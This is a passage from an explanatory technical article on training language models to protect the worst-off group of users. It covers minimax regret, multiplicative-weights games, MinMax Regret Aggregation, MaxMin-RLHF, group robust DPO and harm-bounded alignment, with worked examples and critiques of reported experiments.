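| 4 | 253 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 4.5 |
| 5 | 235 | Labels were only "Principle A" and "Principle B" | No significant effect |

An odds ratio of 2.6 means that if half of the informed participants would help the disadvantaged, about 72% of those behind the veil would. The null result in study 5 suggests that the wording mattered. In the other studies, one option mentioned disadvantaged players, which may have prompted people to think about fairness.

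Weidinger and colleagues then assigned participants to a new field and asked them to choose again. In study 2, some participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now earn more by switching. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Choices to maximise the harvest were less stable. When switching would earn them more, 29% of participants who had made this choice behind the veil kept it, as did 33% of the others.

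In study 1, attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, although Rawls argues for max-min as a cautious response to uncertainty. Mentions of fairness in participants' explanations accounted for 51%. That figure is probably inflated, because participants explained their choices after making them, and "it was fairer" may simply restate the choice. Still, in most of the studies, people behind the veil mentioned fairness more often than informed participants did.

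These results support giving priority to the worst-off, and they may be evidence against minimax regret. The assistant could collect more trees in the richer fields. If its help added 8 trees to a rich-field player's harvest and 3 to a poor-field player's, helping the poor player would leave the rich player with a regret of 8, while helping the rich player would leave the poor player with a regret of 3. Minimax regret would therefore favour maximising the harvest, which most participants behind the veil rejected. But trees earned money, which everyone can use and which Rawls counts as a primary good. The participants might have judged differently if the players had merely disagreed about which answer they liked best.

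The studies offered only two principles, and neither was minimax regret. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments on income distribution by Frohlich and colleagues, in which participants supported guaranteeing everyone a minimum and maximising the total above it. This mixed principle also differs from minimax regret, because it protects people who have little rather than people who could have had much more.

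## How is a model trained to minimise worst-group regret?

We could find the best lottery in the running example by hand because it has only five responses. A language model can give countless responses to every prompt, so a developer has to approach the best policy through many small adjustments. Ordinary training works towards a fixed target, such as a higher average reward. When a developer minimises worst-group regret, the group that training needs to help can change, because reducing the largest regret may leave a different group with the largest regret.

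### Training as a game

The usual solution is to treat training as a game between two players. One of them, the adversary, puts a weight wₖ on each group. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one. The other player chooses the policy. They play for the weighted regret

w₁R₁(π) + … + w_K R_K(π)

which the adversary tries to raise and the policy player tries to lower. Against any given policy, the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the largest regret, so a policy that does as well as possible against the adversary minimises worst-group regret. The game helps because, for given weights, the policy player only has to minimise a weighted average, which is ordinary training.

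An adversary who always put all the weight on the worst-off group would make the policy swing wildly. In the running example, B has the largest regret under P, so the policy player would switch to T. A would then have the largest regret, and the policy player would switch back to P without ever trying Q. The multiplicative weights rule, or Hedge, moves the weights more gradually:

wₖ ∝ exp(η × group k's total regret in all rounds so far)

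The table shows three rounds with step size η = 0.5. The regrets of A, B and C are 0, 7 and 3 under P, and 3, 2 and 2 under Q. No other response has the lowest weighted regret in these rounds.

| Round | Weights on A, B and C | Weighted regret of P | Weighted regret of Q | Choice | Total regrets afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 3.33 | 2.33 | Q | 3, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 0.45, 0.27, 0.27 | 2.74 | 2.45 | Q | 6, 4, 4 |
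| 3 | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | 2.12 | 2.58 | P | 6, 11, 7 |

Group A loses most under Q, so its weight grows until P becomes the policy player's better choice. The solution is the average of all the rounds, a lottery that gives each response in proportion to how often the policy player chose it. The last choice alone is not the solution because P leaves group B with a regret of 7.

To see why the average works, recall that the best lottery leaves no group with a regret above 2.625. Its weighted regret is therefore at most 2.625 whatever the weights, and at least one response in the lottery does no worse than the lottery as a whole. So the policy player never has to accept a weighted regret above 2.625 in any round. The multiplicative weights rule in turn guarantees that the adversary does almost as well over T rounds as if all the weight had been on the worst-off group from the start. Together,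 these facts give

largest average regret ≤ 2.625 + (ln K)/(ηT) + ηM²/8

where M is the largest regret possible in one round. No lottery can get below 2.625, so when the last two terms are small, the average must be close to the best lottery.

More rounds shrink the first of these terms, but only a smaller step shrinks the second. M is 9 in the example, so a step of 0.5 makes the second term about 5, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful. If the game in the table continues, it settles into a cycle of eight rounds in which the policy player chooses Q three times, P three times and T twice. A and B then have an average regret of 3.375, which is worse than always giving Q. With a step of 0.1, the policy player chooses Q seven times and then P, so the average after eight rounds is exactly the best lottery, although convergence is rarely this neat. With the best step for a given number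 of rounds, the error is at most 0.67 after 100 rounds and 0.07 after 10,000.

Language model training departs from this game in two ways. The policy player takes a few gradient steps in each round instead of finding the best reply, and the developer usually keeps the last policy, because averaging would mean storing the model from every round and drawing one at random for each answer. The KL penalty makes the last policy a more reasonable choice. With it, the best reply to the weights is

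π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp([w₁r₁(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)]/β)

which shifts smoothly as the weights change, instead of jumping from Q to P. Once the weights are right, this one policy is the solution to the penalised problem. But the proofs assume that the policy player can find the best reply, or at least that the training loss is convex, and neither holds for a large neural network.

### MinMax Regret Aggregation

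The method of Chidambaram and colleagues, MinMax Regret Aggregation, starts from the policies πₖ that they train for the inferred groups. It then looks for the single policy that minimises, against the worst weights,

Σ wₖ · ([Rₖ(π)]⁺ + β · KL(π ‖ π₀))

where [·]⁺ turns negative numbers into zero. Since the weights add up to one, the KL penalty counts once whatever they are. The full algorithm has five steps:

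1. For each group, generate answers from πₖ and average β log[πₖ(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] over them. This is the group's ceiling, apart from the constant that cancels.
2. Give all groups equal weight and start from π₀.
3. Generate answers from the current policy, and average the same log ratio for each group over these answers. Subtract the result from the ceiling to get the group's regret.
4. Set negative regrets to zero, add the KL penalty, and take a gradient step that lowers the weighted total.
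5. Update the weights by the multiplicative rule and return to step 3.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the log ratio averages 12 on answers from a group's own policy and 5 on answers from the current policy. The group's regret is then 0.1 × (12 − 5) = 0.7. If the average on the current policy's answers rose above 12, the group's regret would count as zero and the group would stop influencing the gradient. Training could then lower that average back to 12, but the regret would count again if it fell below 12.

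Step 3 is expensive because every update needs fresh answers, scored under every group's policy. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore ran a lightweight version in their experiments. It replaces the gradient step on regret with DPO on the stored comparisons, and gives each annotator's comparisons the weight

γᵢ = w₁γᵢ₁ + … + w_K γᵢ_K

where γᵢₖ is the estimated probability that annotator i belongs to group k. After 250 batches of training, it measures the regrets and resets the weights, and it repeats this 20 times.

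Reweighted DPO only approximates the policy player's best reply. The best reply maximises a weighted sum of the groups' rewards, whereas DPO fits a weighted mixture of their choices. These can favour different responses when one group feels much more strongly than another, as explained in the discussion of pooling. Group size also affects the fit, because the formula for γᵢ doesn't divide a group's weight by its number of annotators. When the groups have equal weights, every annotator therefore counts the same, and the first round is the same as pooled training. If one of two groups has 15% of the annotators, its weight would have to be nearly six times the other's for both to have equal influence on the fit.

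The lightweight algorithm as printed has another problem. Its weight update is wₖ ∝ exp(ηRₖ), which uses only the current regret and not the total so far. In the running example with η = 0.5, the first choice of Q produces weights of 0.45, 0.27 and 0.27. These weights select Q again, which produces the same weights, and so the game stays at Q for ever. With gradient steps on the weighted regrets, this update would minimise

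(1/η) · log(exp(ηR₁) + … + exp(ηR_K))

a soft maximum that approaches the largest regret when η is large and behaves like a plain average over groups when η is small. Chidambaram and colleagues used η = 0.01. At that value, a group with a regret of 4 gets only 4% more weight than a group with none. If the same regrets accumulated over 20 rounds, it would get 2.2 times as much. The printed line may be a slip, since the full version names multiplicative weights, but anyone who copies it will get something close to an average.

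A third version, which has a proof of convergence, considers only mixtures of the group policies, so the finished system draws one group's policy at random for each answer. The developer computes every group's regret under every group's policy once, then adds a row of zeros so that negative regret counts as zero. For K groups, this gives a finite game with K columns and K + 1 rows, which a computer can solve without further training. Both players use optimistic Hedge, which counts the latest round twice and subtracts the one before it, on the guess that the next round will resemble the last. After T rounds, the average mixture's worst-group regret is within a multiple of (log K)(log T)/T of the lowest any mixture can achieve, a faster rate than the 1/√T of ordinary Hedge.

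However, the best mixture can be much worse than the best policy. If the KL penalty is weak, the group policies in the running example almost always give P, T and S respectively. The best mixture of these gives P nine times in sixteen and T the rest of the time, and its largest regret is 3.94. Always giving Q would be better, but Q is no group's favourite, so any mixture of the group policies will rarely give it.

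### Two methods from 2024

Two other methods from 2024 use similar games with different payoffs. In the MaxMin-RLHF algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues, the developer first fits a reward model for each group. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and improves the policy for that group, using PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF) with a KL penalty. The adversary here puts all the weight on one group, but small PPO steps limit the swings. In the running example, the group with the lowest average reward is C, so training moves towards S.

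A developer could turn max-min into a regret method by choosing the group with the largest regret instead. This would require a ceiling for each group, which usually means training both a reward model and a policy for each group. Max-min doesn't need the separate policies, but it depends on the arbitrary constants in the rewards.

The other method needs neither reward models nor separate policies. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, by Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, minimises the largest DPO loss among the groups. The DPO loss is the average of −log(the probability that the model assigns to the choice a person made), so it measures how badly the model predicts a group's comparisons. Each update draws one comparison, multiplies its group's weight by an exponential of the loss, and takes a gradient step in proportion to that weight. Each group's weight therefore reflects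 its cumulative loss. The algorithm also divides by the amount of data from each group, so that small groups don't lose influence because of their size.

Ramesh and colleagues put the group's label in the prompt, for instance the name of a country, so the model can answer each group differently. They prove that a worst-case objective then makes no difference at the stage where the policy maximises reward, because giving every group its own best answers is already optimal for the worst-off group. Groups still compete for the model's capacity and training effort, which matters if some are harder to learn or supply less data. They say that their method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult. They also describe a variant with an adjustable compromise between the worst group and the average.

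The convergence proof covers models in which training changes only the last layer. It shows that if the parameters are averaged over T updates, the worst-group loss of the averaged model is within a constant multiple of 1/√T of the smallest possible. However, the algorithm as printed returns the parameters from the last update rather than the average.

This method's acronym, GRPO, more often stands for Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning method from DeepSeek. In that method, a "group" is a set of answers that the model gives to the same prompt, not a group of people.

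### Why the largest loss is the wrong target

A group can have a high loss because the model serves it badly or because the group's choices are hard to predict. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a simple example. One source of data always produces 0.1, and another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model must predict both with a single number, either 0.3 or 0.6, and the loss is the squared error.

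| Prediction | Loss on steady source | Loss on noisy source | Largest loss | Excess on steady source | Excess on noisy source | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | **0.03** |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | **0.26** | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

A candidate's excess on a source is its loss minus the lowest loss that either candidate achieves on that source. Minimising the largest loss selects 0.6, which, compared with 0.3, reduces the noisy source's loss by 0.03 and raises the steady source's by 0.21. Minimising the largest excess selects 0.3, because subtracting the lowest achievable loss removes the part due to noise, as in the regressions of Mo and colleagues.

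Something similar happens when one reward model has to predict the preferences of two groups. Suppose group A chooses y₁ over y₂ 95% of the time, while group B chooses y₂ 60% of the time. The lowest possible loss on each group separately is 0.20 for A and 0.67 for B. B's is higher because its choices are nearly random.

| Target | Predicted chance of choosing y₁ | Loss for A | Loss for B | Excess for A | Excess for B |
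|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest largest loss | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| Smallest largest excess | 70% | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With raw loss, the model learns that the two responses are equally good. It would learn the same if A chose y₁ only 51% of the time, because two groups that lean in opposite directions always have equal losses at 50%, however strong or weak their preferences are. A high loss may also mean only that a group has no common view, since members of a demographic group often disagree with each other. A worst-loss method would then put most weight on the group with the least to gain.

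Excess loss corrects this, but it still measures prediction rather than utility. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with good aggregation properties may not produce a policy that has them. In this example, a prediction of 70% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.86. If the starting policy gives both responses equally often and β is 0.1, the trained policy gives y₂ about once in 5,600 answers. If we infer the groups' utilities from their choices, the lottery that minimises worst-group regret would give y₂ 12% of the time. A developer who wants to limit regret in the answers users receive therefore has to measure it on the policy's answers, as the full version of MinMax Regret Aggregation does.

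Minimising the largest excess isn't always the better choice, even when the goal is prediction. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with three candidate models, shown here with their small number ε set to 0.01.

| Model | Loss for group 1 | Loss for group 2 | Largest loss | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.5** |
| Third | 0.51 | 0.4 | **0.51** | 0.51 |

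Minimising the largest excess selects the second model. The third would lower group 2's loss by 0.5 and raise group 1's by only 0.01, and Agarwal and Zhang consider it arguably the right choice. The rule misses the third model because it considers only the group with the largest excess. Subtracting the best loss is not the cause, since minimising the average squared excess also subtracts it and selects the third model.

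### Estimating each group's best result

The developer must find each group's best loss or reward in order to subtract it. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm solves a full training problem in every round, which takes too long with large datasets. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, instead train one extra model per group alongside the shared one. In each round, their method draws one example from every group, improves that group's own model, and uses that model's current loss as the estimate of the group's best loss. After t rounds with m groups, the error in the shared model's largest excess loss across groups is of order √((log m)/t), apart from logarithmic factors in t. This is nearly the best possible rate even for methods that subtract nothing. The proof requires convex losses.

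These estimates can be wrong in either direction. While a group's own model is still poorly trained, its loss is too high, so the group appears to have little to gain and gets too little protection. If the developer fully trains the group's model but measures its loss on the data it was trained on, the loss will look too low and the excess too large, especially for a small group. Measuring the loss on comparisons held out from training removes the second error but not the first.

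The algorithm of Mo and colleagues also fits each group first. At the solution, groups often have equal regret, as A and B do in the best lottery, and plain gradient steps then tend to alternate between favouring one group and another. To address this, the algorithm chooses the group weights in each step by solving a small optimisation problem with one unknown per group. This problem accounts for the groups' regrets and how much a change that helps one group also helps the others. For smooth, strongly convex losses, the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

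### Combining finished policies

Some newer methods avoid most of the training by combining policies that already exist. The formula for the best reply shows how. If every group policy has the form πₖ ∝ π₀ exp(rₖ/β), then the best policy for a weighted sum of rewards is

π(y | x) ∝ π₁(y | x)^w₁ × … × π_K(y | x)^w_K

In practice, a developer approximates this product by combining the policies' probabilities for each next piece of text as the model writes. Unlike a mixture, the product can favour a compromise. In the running example with equal weights, it gives Q the highest probability because Q has the largest total utility.

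Xiong and Singh use such products in projection optimization, their 2025 method for max-min and other power means. The developer sets a target, such as a minimum level for every reward. In each round, the method generates answers with the current weights, estimates the average rewards, and finds the nearest point that meets the target. The direction from the current rewards to that point determines the next weights, so the rewards that fall furthest short get the most weight. In their experiments, they used seven rounds and estimated the rewards from 100 samples, with no retraining once they had a policy and a reward model for each objective.

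Projection optimization doesn't minimise regret, but it could be adapted to. One option is to make each group's own ceiling the target. The distance to the target is then the square root of the sum of squared regrets, and minimising that distance gives the α = 2 compromise with equal weights for all groups. Another option is to make the target that no group is more than c below its ceiling. The smallest c that a policy can achieve is the minimax regret. Xiong and Singh didn't test either variant.

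*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies the game to finished models without changing them. Its method chooses the lottery over models that does best against an adversary who sets the weights on groups of annotators. The adversary can move these weights only a limited distance from the groups' estimated shares of the population, and the limit shrinks as the sample grows. This protects against errors in the estimated shares. With a large sample, however, the weights stay close to those shares, so a small group gets little of the protection that minimax regret would give it.

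### What the training costs

Chidambaram and colleagues report that one DPO run on Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, took about 15 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The lightweight aggregation took about six hours, with about an hour to generate and score the first answers and 15 minutes for each of its 20 rounds. They also trained four group policies over five rounds of inferring the groups. If each policy needed one DPO run per round, that took another five hours. The whole procedure would take about 11 hours, compared with 15 minutes for pooled training. With known groups, it would take about seven hours.

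Memory grows in proportion to the number of groups, and computing time grows at least as fast. At two bytes per parameter, each copy of the model takes about 14 gigabytes. Four group policies, the starting policy and the current policy therefore need about 84 gigabytes, plus the extra memory for training. The group policies can share some of their parameters, which reduces the total.

| Method | What sets the group weights | What the developer trains for each group | Main work in each round |
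|---|---|---|---|
| MinMax Regret Aggregation, full | Regret | A policy | Generate answers, score them under every group policy, update the model |
| MinMax Regret Aggregation, lightweight | Regret | A policy | Reweighted DPO, then one round of generating and scoring |
| MinMax Regret Aggregation, mixture | Regret | A policy | Arithmetic on a table of regrets |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Lowest reward | A reward model | Generate answers and update with PPO |
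| Group Robust Preference Optimization | Cumulative loss | Nothing | One DPO update |
| Projection optimization | Distance from target rewards | A policy and a reward model | Generate and score a small sample |

Combining group policies saves computing in training, but some of that saving is lost when the model is used. With a mixture, the developer has to keep every group policy available, though each answer comes from only one. With a product of the policies, all of them have to run for each piece of text, so with four groups an answer needs about four times as much computing. A single trained policy needs no more computing to run than an ordinary model, and if the model has many users, this saving can soon outweigh the extra hours of training.

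A developer who has reward models can in principle calculate ceilings without training any group policies. If the KL penalty counts as part of utility, a group's ceiling is exactly the average over prompts of

β · log(average of exp(rₖ(x, y)/β) over answers from π₀)

and estimating this requires only answers from the starting model. But with β = 0.1, an answer whose reward is higher by 1 counts about 22,000 times as much in the inner average. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on whether the sample happens to include the group's rare best answers. It will usually be too low for groups whose favourite answers the starting model seldom gives, and their regret will look smaller than it is.

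## What have experiments found, and what does protection cost?

Protecting the worst-off group takes computing time, and a policy that lowers one group's regret also usually gives other groups less than they could have had. In the running example, moving from P, the choice under averaging, to the best lottery for minimax regret lowers average utility by 12% and the largest regret by more than 60%. With a real language model, researchers have to estimate both figures, and they often report only the reduction in the largest regret.

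### Worst-group regret with simulated users

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the lightweight version of MinMax Regret Aggregation on Mistral 7B, using two sets of simulated annotators. For one set, they used GlobalOpinionQA's survey results for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan to create 1,500 users who each answered 32 questions. The chance that a user picked an answer matched the share of people in their country who had given it, and one of the other answers, chosen at random, counted as rejected. For example, a Mexican user had an 84% chance of supporting the use of the army to fight drug traffickers and a 13% chance of opposing it, and otherwise refused to answer or didn't know.

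The other dataset used 990 phrases about personality, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored on one of five traits. The researchers invented three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each simulated user chose among phrases once. For both datasets, the method used four inferred groups. "Uniform mixing" in the table means giving each of the four group policies equal weight.

| Data | Method | Regret of group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Largest regret |
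|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | MinMax Regret Aggregation | 0 | 0 | 1.73 | 0 | **1.73** |
| Survey | Pooled DPO | 0.78 | 0 | 3.18 | 0 | 3.18 |
| Survey | Uniform mixing | 2.84 | 2.61 | 3.54 | 0 | 3.54 |
| Personality | MinMax Regret Aggregation | 0 | 3.44 | 0 | 1.74 | **3.44** |
| Personality | Pooled DPO | 0 | 4.14 | 0 | 1.46 | 4.14 |
| Personality | Uniform mixing | 5.98 | 6.26 | 4.44 | 4.80 | 6.26 |

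On the survey data, Chidambaram and colleagues' method reduced the largest regret by 46% compared with pooled DPO and by 51% compared with uniform mixing. On the personality data, the reductions were 17% and 45%, respectively. They write that their method beat both alternatives on the personality data, "almost halving the regret values". It almost halved regret compared with uniform mixing, but not compared with pooled DPO, which is what a developer would otherwise use. Uniform mixing is a weak baseline, since it did worse than pooled DPO on both datasets.

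In the table's personality data, group 2's regret fell from 4.14 to 3.44, but group 4's rose from 1.46 to 1.74. The table may not show other losses, because negative regret counts as zero. A group whose regret rose from −2 to 0 would show no change, so we can't tell from these figures what happened to average utility.

The average regret of 1.73 is small only compared with the alternatives, though Chidambaram and colleagues call it modest. In their simulated survey, a user choosing between answers a and b chose a with probability pₐ/(pₐ + p_b), where pₐ and p_b are the shares of the country giving each answer. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward of ln p for each answer, so for the Mexican user "support" is worth ln(84/13), or 1.9, more than "oppose". If the learned rewards are accurate, an average regret of 1.73 is nearly as bad as always giving this user the minority answer.

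The same calculation shows that these utilities measure agreement within a country, not how strongly people feel. On a question with two answers, a country that splits 84 to 13 has nearly four times as much at stake as one that splits 62 to 38. The rule will therefore favour countries whose people agree, even if people in a divided country care more.

The regrets also depend on the group policies that guided the training. If those policies misrepresent a group, training will aim at the wrong target, and hitting that target will count as success. The personality results list four groups although there were only three personalities, so the figures can't be the regrets of the personalities themselves. The researchers had written down each personality's rewards, so calculating regret from those rewards would have been a stronger test. They also give only one figure per group and method, with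 no measure of how much it varies between training runs.

### Win rates under max-min

Chakraborty and colleagues compared max-min with pooled training on Tulu2-7B, another model with about seven billion parameters. They used three datasets, P1 to P3, each with two groups, A and B, whose members GPT-4 simulated from written preferences. GPT-4 also compared each trained model's answers to 50 test prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging them from each group's point of view. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. In the 10:1 row, A is the majority.

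| Training | P1, group A | P1, group B | P2, group A | P2, group B | P3, group A | P3, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Pooled, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

With pooled training at 10:1, the minority's win rate is below 50% in every dataset, so on these figures the minority would have been better off with the untrained model. Under max-min, the minority's win rate is 10 to 15 points higher and the majority's is slightly higher too, so max-min appears to protect the minority without making the majority worse off.

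However, the max-min model appears to have learned from equal numbers of users in each group, so it should be compared with pooled training at 1:1. Its advantage then shrinks to between 2 and 8 points for group B and under 2 points for group A. Changing the pooled data from 10:1 to 1:1 accounts for more than 60% of group B's total gain. A developer who knows the groups could get that part of the gain by collecting or weighting the data equally, without a worst-group rule.

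The tests also used only fifty prompts, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is larger than most of the differences between max-min and pooled training at 1:1. Max-min's advantage over pooled training at 10:1 is more convincing because it appears in all three datasets, though the three tests share the same prompts and judge.

A win rate against the original model doesn't measure regret, because both groups can prefer the trained model while one of them still scores far below the best it could get.

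In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, max-min training produced film reviews that were both positive and short. Since the two groups' wishes hardly conflicted, this is little evidence of how much a developer should expect to give up when no answer suits both groups.

Ramesh and colleagues applied Group Robust Preference Optimization to survey opinions from five countries. Compared with training that ignored group performance, it improved results for the worst-performing groups, made losses more equal across groups and predicted choices more accurately. Because the prompt named the country, the improvement mostly reflects more even learning and is little evidence of what happens when one answer has to serve everyone. Ramesh and colleagues warn that the worst-case objective may be too conservative and lower average performance.

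### A floor for everyone

These methods give priority to the worst-off group and accept whatever average results. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose the reverse, which they call harm-bounded alignment. The developer maximises average utility on the condition that

Uₙ(π) ≥ bₙ for every person n

where bₙ is that person's floor. As in their analysis of pooling, each prompt offers two responses, and a utility of zero is what a person gets when the model picks between them at random. Reversing all of a policy's choices changes the sign of everyone's utility, so the worst a person can get is minus their ceiling.

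If every floor is zero, nobody does worse than under random choice. A developer can always meet this condition, because a model that chooses at random meets it. If the developer instead raises a common floor as far as possible and uses the average to choose among the policies that reach that floor, the result is max-min.

A floor can also depend on what each person could have had. With Hₙ for the person's ceiling, the condition

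Uₙ(π) ≥ −ε · Hₙ

limits a person's loss to a share ε of their greatest achievable utility. If ε is 0.05 and the ceiling is 10, their utility can't fall below −0.5. This loss counts from random choice, not from the ceiling, so the person's regret could still be 10.5. To limit regret itself, a developer would set each floor at Hₙ − c. The smallest c that some policy can satisfy is the minimax regret, and a larger c leaves more room to raise the average.

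The running example shows what such a cap costs. For each cap, the best policy is a mixture of P and Q.

| Largest regret allowed | Share of P | Share of Q | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100% | 0% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 40% | 7.1 |
| 4 | 40% | 60% | 6.9 |
| 3 | 20% | 80% | 6.7 |
| 2.625 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 6.6 |

Lowering the cap by 1 reduces average utility by 0.2. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that a solution of this kind also maximises a weighted average in which people at their floor count for more than their share of the population. Here, for any cap between 2.625 and 7, group B's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.4. At that weight, P and Q have the same score, so the policy can mix them. They also prove that as the floors tighten, each further step of the same size reduces average utility by at least as much as the one before. In a larger problem, the first steps usually reduce average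 utility least, because the developer can start with the changes that lower it least.

They then calculated harm-bounded policies for 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. They used each annotator's past choices to estimate their preferences as weights on 15 response features, and calculated utilities without training a language model. As the floor rose towards zero, it affected more people. Nobody fell below it, differences between people shrank, and average utility declined. They show the decline in graphs but don't state its size.

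Most of the loss from protection came from a few annotators who would otherwise have fallen below the floor. Removing one of them from the data also removed that person's floor, and everyone else gained. The pattern was similar when each person's floor was set below zero by 5% of their own ceiling.

Some of these annotators may have unusual preferences, while others may only appear to because their preferences were estimated inaccurately. The typical annotator made about 57 comparisons, and the fitted preferences correctly predicted 74.5% of held-out choices. The researchers also split each annotator's comparisons in half and used each half to estimate how much each annotator helped or harmed the others. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. In the kidney allocation data, which had about 480 comparisons per person, the correlation was 0.90.

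Average results were more stable. When the researchers measured utility with a more flexible formula, the policy chosen with the old formula lost only 4% of average utility. But the correlation between individuals' utilities under the two formulas was 0.79, so some people's positions changed considerably. An individual floor depends on these uncertain estimates, so a developer who enforces it strictly may sacrifice average utility to correct a measurement error.

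Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much average utility is lost under another rule that spreads benefits more evenly, a random dictatorship with equal chances for everyone. It lost 26% of the best average utility on Community Alignment, 16% for kidney allocation, 31% for food donations and 42% for moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The losses were smaller where people agreed more. With decisive choices, individual utilities varied least under this rule, but some Community Alignment annotators still did worse than under random choice. Spreading influence evenly can therefore greatly reduce average utility without guaranteeing anyone a minimum.

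### Choosing how much weight to give the worst-off

A cap on regret is one way to move gradually between the average and the worst-off group, like the parameters α and ρ discussed earlier. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe another, called public spirit. It starts from a reference policy and allows a change only if, for every person,

(1 − γ) × the person's loss ≤ γ × the gain in average utility

At γ = 0, nobody may lose anything. As γ rises, the condition allows people to lose more for the same gain in average utility. Suppose the reference policy in the running example is Q and the condition applies to groups. Moving to P lowers group B's utility by 5 and raises average utility by 1, so it is allowed only if γ is at least 5/6. Choosing γ is therefore a fairly concrete moral choice, although which moves it allows depends on which policy the developer takes as the reference.

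Ding and colleagues measured how much such parameters matter when a developer can afford human labels for only some comparisons. A language model labels the rest, and a person's "utility" is the accuracy of the labels that represent them. The main experiments used four collections of invented user profiles with synthetic preferences, and a budget for human labels on 20% of the comparisons.

Changing ρ from 1 (averaging) to −5 raised utility for the worst-represented tenth of users by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. A better method for choosing which labels to buy raised it by 3.2 to 4.6 points over the strongest alternative. Doubling the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of users raised their utility by 9 to 10 points, but it used more than a third of the budget and lowered both average utility and the utility of the worst-represented users.

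Even a ρ of −5 had little effect because users' utilities were close together. Before any labels were bought, utility in the Africa collection averaged 0.82 overall and 0.77 for the worst-represented tenth. The method adds 0.5 to each score and gives each user a priority proportional to that total raised to the power ρ − 1. The worst-represented users therefore got only about (1.32/1.27)⁶, or 1.25, times the priority of an average user. A developer can't judge how protective a rule is from its parameter without knowing the range of the utilities.

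The differences became even smaller after Ding and colleagues trained a model with four billion parameters on the labels. In the two collections where they compared four settings of the weights and ρ, each measure of utility varied by at most 0.13 points for users in the training data. Better label selection gained at least 0.37 points over two simpler methods. In this experiment, finding out what people wanted mattered more than the formula for balancing their claims. The result might not apply to choosing a policy, because two users can both have accurate labels even if they want incompatible answers.

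### What these results can support

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare minimax regret, max-min, Nash welfare and averaging on the same human preference data. Chidambaram and colleagues did not test max-min or Nash welfare, and Chakraborty and colleagues did not test minimax regret. Neither of the two closest comparisons on human data includes a rule that limits regret. Bakker and colleagues' 2022 study of consensus statements varied the welfare function, and the Community Alignment calculations compare averaging, pooled training, random dictatorship and floors.

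The calculation would be fairly easy to extend. Finding the minimax regret policy from the preferences that Wojtowicz and colleagues have already estimated is a linear optimisation problem, as is finding the max-min policy. It would be harder to train models on the results and ask new people from each group to compare them with each other and with the model that best suits their own group. Only the comparison with their own group's best model would measure regret directly.

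So far, the experiments give reasonable evidence that worst-group methods can do what their designers intended when the groups are distinct and the preferences are consistent, but much weaker evidence that real users would notice a benefit. Simulated annotators don't get tired or misread a question, and researchers created the groups they belong to. When GPT-4 both supplies the preferences and judges the results, a high win rate may partly reflect how GPT-4 interprets the instructions. Ding and colleagues asked 13 people to rank answers, but they judged how well each answer suited an invented profile, not which answer they wanted themselves.

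Experiments with two to four groups probably also understate how much protection would sacrifice with more groups. When a developer splits a group, each part can have its own best policy, so the average of the parts' ceilings is at least as high as the old group's ceiling. Some part must therefore have at least as much regret as the whole group did. Splitting groups can raise the smallest achievable worst-group regret but never lower it, and keeping every part under the same cap requires at least as large a sacrifice as keeping the whole group under it.

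The effect of model size is harder to predict. The trained models had seven billion parameters or fewer, far below the largest current systems. A more capable model might find more answers that satisfy several groups at once, as the short, positive film reviews did, so protection would require a smaller sacrifice. But a more capable model tailored to one group could also serve that group better, which would raise the ceilings. Regret would then fall only if the shared model improved more than the tailored ones.

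## What counts as a group, and can hidden groups be found?

Dividing a group more finely can change which response the rule picks, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose group A in the running example has two equal halves, A1 and A2. A1 values Q at 4, A2 values it at 10, and they agree on everything else. Group A's averages are the same as before.

| Response | Regret of A1 | Regret of A2 | Regret of B | Regret of C | Largest regret, A whole | Largest regret, A split |
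|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Q | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | **3** | 6 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | **4** |
| S | 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| T | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

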